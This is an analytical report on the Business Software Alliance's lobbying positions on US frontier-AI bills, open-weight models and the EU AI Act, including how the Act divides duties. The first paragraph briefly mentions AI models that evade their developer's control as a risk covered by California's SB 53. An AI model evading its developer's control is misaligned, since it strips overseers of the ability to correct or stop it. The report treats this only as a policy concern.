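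On frontier models, BSA accepted that some safety rules may be appropriate, but only for material risks to national security, such as models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced cyberattacks. SB 53 also covers models that evade their developer's control, a risk BSA left out. Under BSA's approach, the rules would apply only to models that exceed a high threshold of computing power and also meet a test of dangerous capabilities. This would exempt large but harmless models, along with any dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold.

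BSA did not want companies to send regulators routine reports about their AI systems, arguing that regular reporting is burdensome and risks leaks. BSA would let regulators request documents when there might be a violation, with protection for trade secrets. But a regulator may see no sign that a hiring system is biased until someone has looked at the test results. For frontier models, BSA would tolerate some incident reports, for example when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

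BSA supported a legal requirement that AI-generated images, audio and video carry machine-readable marks recording where the content came from. It opposed visible labels because people can easily remove or fake them. But people can also remove hidden marks, and viewers learn nothing from them unless the app or website displays them.

The largest change from Espinel's 2023 testimony is that the seven priorities in the July letter don't include requiring impact assessments or risk management programs for high-risk uses. As late as August 2025, BSA told California that it still supported both requirements. In May 2026, it told Colorado's senators that a good law encourages companies to "conduct robust testing", which is vaguer than a duty to assess a system every year.

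The omission weakens BSA's case for displacing state rules on high-risk AI. In California, BSA had offered impact assessments as the alternative to audits, but it asked Congress to displace the state rules without asking it to require either. BSA may have judged that this Congress would not pass such a duty, and a list of priorities need not contain everything an organisation supports.

### Frontier bills and open-weight models

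BSA appears to have taken no public position on the FRONTIER Act or on Cantwell's framework for catastrophic AI risks. Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced the act on July 23, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set national rules on independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Cantwell published her framework in October.

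By late November, Congress was considering a federal "floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, so it would not give BSA the single national standard it wants.

BSA has been more outspoken about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. It supported them in comments to NTIA in 2024. In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including BSA members Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Cisco, urged American policymakers not to restrict them prematurely. Espinel followed in August with BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that BSA pressed lawmakers again in early December to preserve access.

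BSA's members build products on both open and closed models, and they benefit when they can choose a cheaper one or switch suppliers. Espinel also argued that open models help defenders find security flaws and researchers study how AI works. She asked for government guidance on checking where a model came from, neutral rules for federal purchasing, and investment in shared security tools. She also asked that the law "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", so that an organisation's responsibility would depend on how it uses and governs a system, whether or not the weights are open.

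That works for a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can find and fine. It is less effective against a criminal who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. In their July statement, the 32 signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace, as summarised in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

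BSA's position on open weights is also hard to reconcile with its July letter. In that letter, BSA treated the theft of a frontier model's weights as serious enough that a developer might have to report it to the government. If the developer published the same weights, criminals could get them without stealing them, yet Espinel wanted policy not to depend on whether weights are open. Albright's January proposal would at least require the developer of a dangerous frontier model to have a safety framework, but he did not say whether that framework could stop a release.

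## What did BSA ask for in the EU AI Act, and what did it get?

The EU already has a single AI law for its whole market, which is what BSA wants from Congress. BSA said it supported the aims of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. BSA has disagreed with EU legislators mainly over what the Act should require of companies that make general-purpose AI.

The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, have to meet requirements for things like data quality and human oversight before they go on sale. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act sets no rules for spam filters and most other AI.

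### Why general-purpose AI became the main dispute

The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. A model that can draft a sales email and also rank job applicants has no single use, so it did not fit any of the risk levels. The Commission at first saw no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to meeting minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). The group researches and campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Camille Schyns wrote the report, drawing on documents the group had obtained through freedom of information requests.

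In 2022 France was chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and proposed duties for the makers of multi-purpose systems. These would have been lighter than the duties for high-risk AI, and the makers would have checked their own compliance. Governments were split in May, and some wanted to leave out general-purpose AI altogether. At an event described in SME Europe's *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*, Commission official Irina Orssich argued for including it. She said companies that use a model may be unable to comply with the high-risk rules because they had no part in designing it, while the maker was involved from the start.

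On September 27, 2022, BSA (2022) and nine other associations urged the EU to reject these proposals. They argued that covering general-purpose AI would overturn the Act's focus on risk, put "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow AI adoption. BSA told Corporate Europe Observatory that general-purpose AI "is used mainly in low-risk cases". *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022) quotes BSA's policy director, Matteo Quattrocchi, who wanted duties to fall on "the entities best placed to mitigate challenges and concerns". BSA also seeks this role-based responsibility in US bills.

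BSA is probably right that most uses are low-risk. But thousands of products can run on one model, including some that screen job applicants. If the model treats foreign-sounding names worse, every screening tool built on it may do the same, and the model's maker is often best placed to fix the problem. The maker should then have some of the duty under Quattrocchi's own test.

Small firms disagreed about whether the exemption would help them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* pointed out that many small developers depend on AI from a handful of companies. If the law exempted those suppliers, small firms would have to make their products comply without having built the models inside them. The Alliance wanted makers of the most advanced models to "carry a fair share of the burden". Its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told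 Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign BSA's statement. The Alliance advised those firms not to sign.

Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign, though it says its sponsors have no vote. It replied that it forms its positions in consultation with its member associations and that "many European startups are in the scope, too". That is a fair point for start-ups that train their own general-purpose models, but those that build hiring software on another company's model would lose from the exemption, and there are presumably many more of them.

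In December 2022 the Council put off deciding which rules should apply to general-purpose AI. It asked the Commission to study the question and settle it at least a year and a half later. BSA had not won the exclusion it wanted, but there were no firm duties yet.

### The charge that BSA acted for Microsoft

Corporate Europe Observatory cited BSA's statement as an example of large technology companies lobbying through other groups. Schyns wrote that Microsoft had created BSA in 1988, and that critics had accused BSA of acting for Microsoft and of targeting small businesses to win their support.

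Microsoft was in fact one of BSA's six founders, and Schyns offers no document showing that it wrote or ordered the 2022 statement. Microsoft did want the same result. It told the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI. But Google and the employers' group BusinessEurope made similar arguments, as did the US government in a paper it sent to the Czechs that same September.

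BSA published the statement under its own name, and Microsoft lobbied under its own name too, so neither position was secret. The approaches to small firms that Toffaletti described are more troubling, because politicians may give a small firm's signature more weight if they don't know who asked for it. He attributed those approaches to "Big Tech", not BSA. BSA defended the statement on its merits in a comment to the Observatory, but does not appear to have publicly answered the charge about Microsoft.

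### The letters of 2023

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, surprised EU legislators. The European Parliament then decided to regulate the models behind such systems. BSA could no longer expect the EU to leave these models out of the Act, and it asked for less.

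On September 20, 2023, BSA asked for a "precise and feasible" definition of high-risk uses (Agence Europe, *AI Act, Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions*, 2023). Nine days later it joined about 15 associations in a letter to the negotiators. They wanted no strict requirements on general-purpose systems, and they wanted developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses of their products or limit their liability for what other people did with them (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023).

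BSA and five other associations wrote again on November 27, less than two weeks before the final deal. In the statement, published as DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), they objected to plans for a class of "high impact" models, because the criteria had no clear link to the risk of the products built on them. They opposed new copyright duties, saying existing EU law was enough. They also asked for a formal mechanism for model makers to share information about a model's capabilities and limits with deployers, and said small firms needed this too.

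### What the final Act requires

The Act became law in 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The table compares BSA's requests with the Act's articles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces those articles with later changes marked.

| BSA's request | What the Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave general-purpose AI out | Article 53 puts duties on makers of general-purpose models | Refused |
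| Put duties on the company best placed to meet them | Article 25 puts the high-risk duties on a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use | Largely granted |
| Let developers prohibit high-risk uses | Article 25 spares a developer that clearly does so from handing over documentation for such uses | Largely granted |
| Make model makers share information | Article 53 makes them describe a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it | Granted |
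| Add no copyright duties | Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Refused |
| Create no "high impact" class without a clear link to risk | Article 51 creates a class of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to it above 10²⁵ training operations | Refused |
| Protect open-source development | Article 53 exempts open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk | Partly granted |
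| Define high-risk uses precisely and flexibly | Article 6 exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural tasks | Partly granted |

If a small software company uses OpenAI's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the small company has to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems. OpenAI has to document the model and explain what it can and can't do, but it doesn't have to show that the model is fit for hiring. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires OpenAI to test it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

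BSA therefore did not get its main request, but the Act divides duties in a way close to what it had argued for. The Digital SME Alliance got the information its members needed, though the small firm must still do most of the work of making a hiring tool comply.

The Act also lets most makers of hiring or credit software check their own compliance, without an outside auditor. BSA has fought for that in California. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already allowed self-checking, so BSA's later campaign on general-purpose AI can't explain why it is in the Act.

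### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model makers in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. In January 2025, BSA (2025) and seven other associations complained that the code was being drafted in a rush and went beyond the Act, particularly on copyright.

Others thought the drafts were getting too weak. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that the third draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and reduce some risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, as Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*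 reports.

When the final code came out on July 10, BSA (2025) welcomed more flexibility and stronger protection for trade secrets, and said the Commission had partly addressed its concerns. BSA still found the chapters on copyright and systemic risk burdensome.

BSA's other complaint was about timing. The duties took effect on August 2, but the guidelines on which models they covered appeared only on July 18. Until then many companies couldn't tell whether the law applied to them, and BSA (2025) objected that they had "no grace period". The late guidance was a real problem, but the Commission could not fine model makers until August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. BSA had also written that the code itself would become "binding", although signing it was voluntary.

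BSA disliked the guidelines' use of a computing-power threshold to define a general-purpose model, because the threshold would need constant updating. It was especially concerned about companies that adapt models for narrow business uses. But under the guidelines, a company that adapts a model generally takes on the maker's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, which few business customers would come near. A year later, BSA itself proposed a computing threshold to US senators, combined with a test of dangerous capabilities.

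### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

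On January 29, 2025, BSA and other industry groups asked the EU to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive (BSA, 2025). They argued that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered software and that the EU should first see how that directive worked. They also said a new law might disrupt the contracts businesses use to divide liability.

Neither argument applies well to a rejected job applicant, who usually has no contract with the company that made the hiring software. The Product Liability Directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, but not discrimination by itself. The applicant could still sue under discrimination law, but without the proposed directive's help in getting evidence.

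On February 11, 13 days after BSA's statement, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and it did so in October. The timing is weak evidence that BSA changed anyone's mind. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement among governments. US Vice President JD Vance had also just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were poor even before that.

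### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package to simplify the Act. BSA (2026) backed much of it in January, including looser rules on monitoring systems after sale. It also asked for changes to the high-risk categories, and for rules on general-purpose models to depend more on a model's capabilities. In April, as negotiations on the final text began, BSA (2026) opposed any additions that would expand duties for developers or deployers.

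Negotiators reached a deal in May. BSA complained that the deal diluted or reversed many of the Commission's measures and contained only two real simplifications: the delay to the high-risk rules and an exemption for machinery. BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission’s Ambition* (2026) doesn't mention that the Commission can now limit the Act's application where laws on products such as toys or medical devices have similar AI requirements, a third change that companies may find useful.

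Parliament approved the package on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on June 29. It came into force on July 27. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must comply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.
- High-risk AI built into regulated products must comply from August 2, 2028.

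The package also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026.

The delay was the most valuable part for BSA's members, but it had a practical reason. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies would use to comply. They published the first one only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

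Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed in January that the wider package of digital reforms was largely the result of lobbying by technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The two groups were judging the Commission's proposals, while BSA was complaining about the deal that followed. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the final changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

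### What the meeting records can show

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 1,012 declared meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of the European Parliament by mid-January 2023. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56% of them. Google had 28, the consumer group BEUC 18 and Microsoft 14. BSA was not in the top ten, where the lowest total was nine, so it had at most eight declared meetings.

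That suggests BSA was not a leading lobbyist in Parliament, but the count ends almost a year before the final deal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that the corporate share of such meetings rose to 66% in 2023. BSA also worked through coalitions, and one of its partners, DOT Europe, was in the top ten.

Members of Parliament had to report meetings only if they were leading the work on a law for their committee or party group, and Schyns found that some of them did so only after the Observatory contacted them. National diplomats in the Council, which postponed the question of general-purpose AI in 2022, did not have to declare meetings, and neither did parliamentary assistants. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because they do the drafting.
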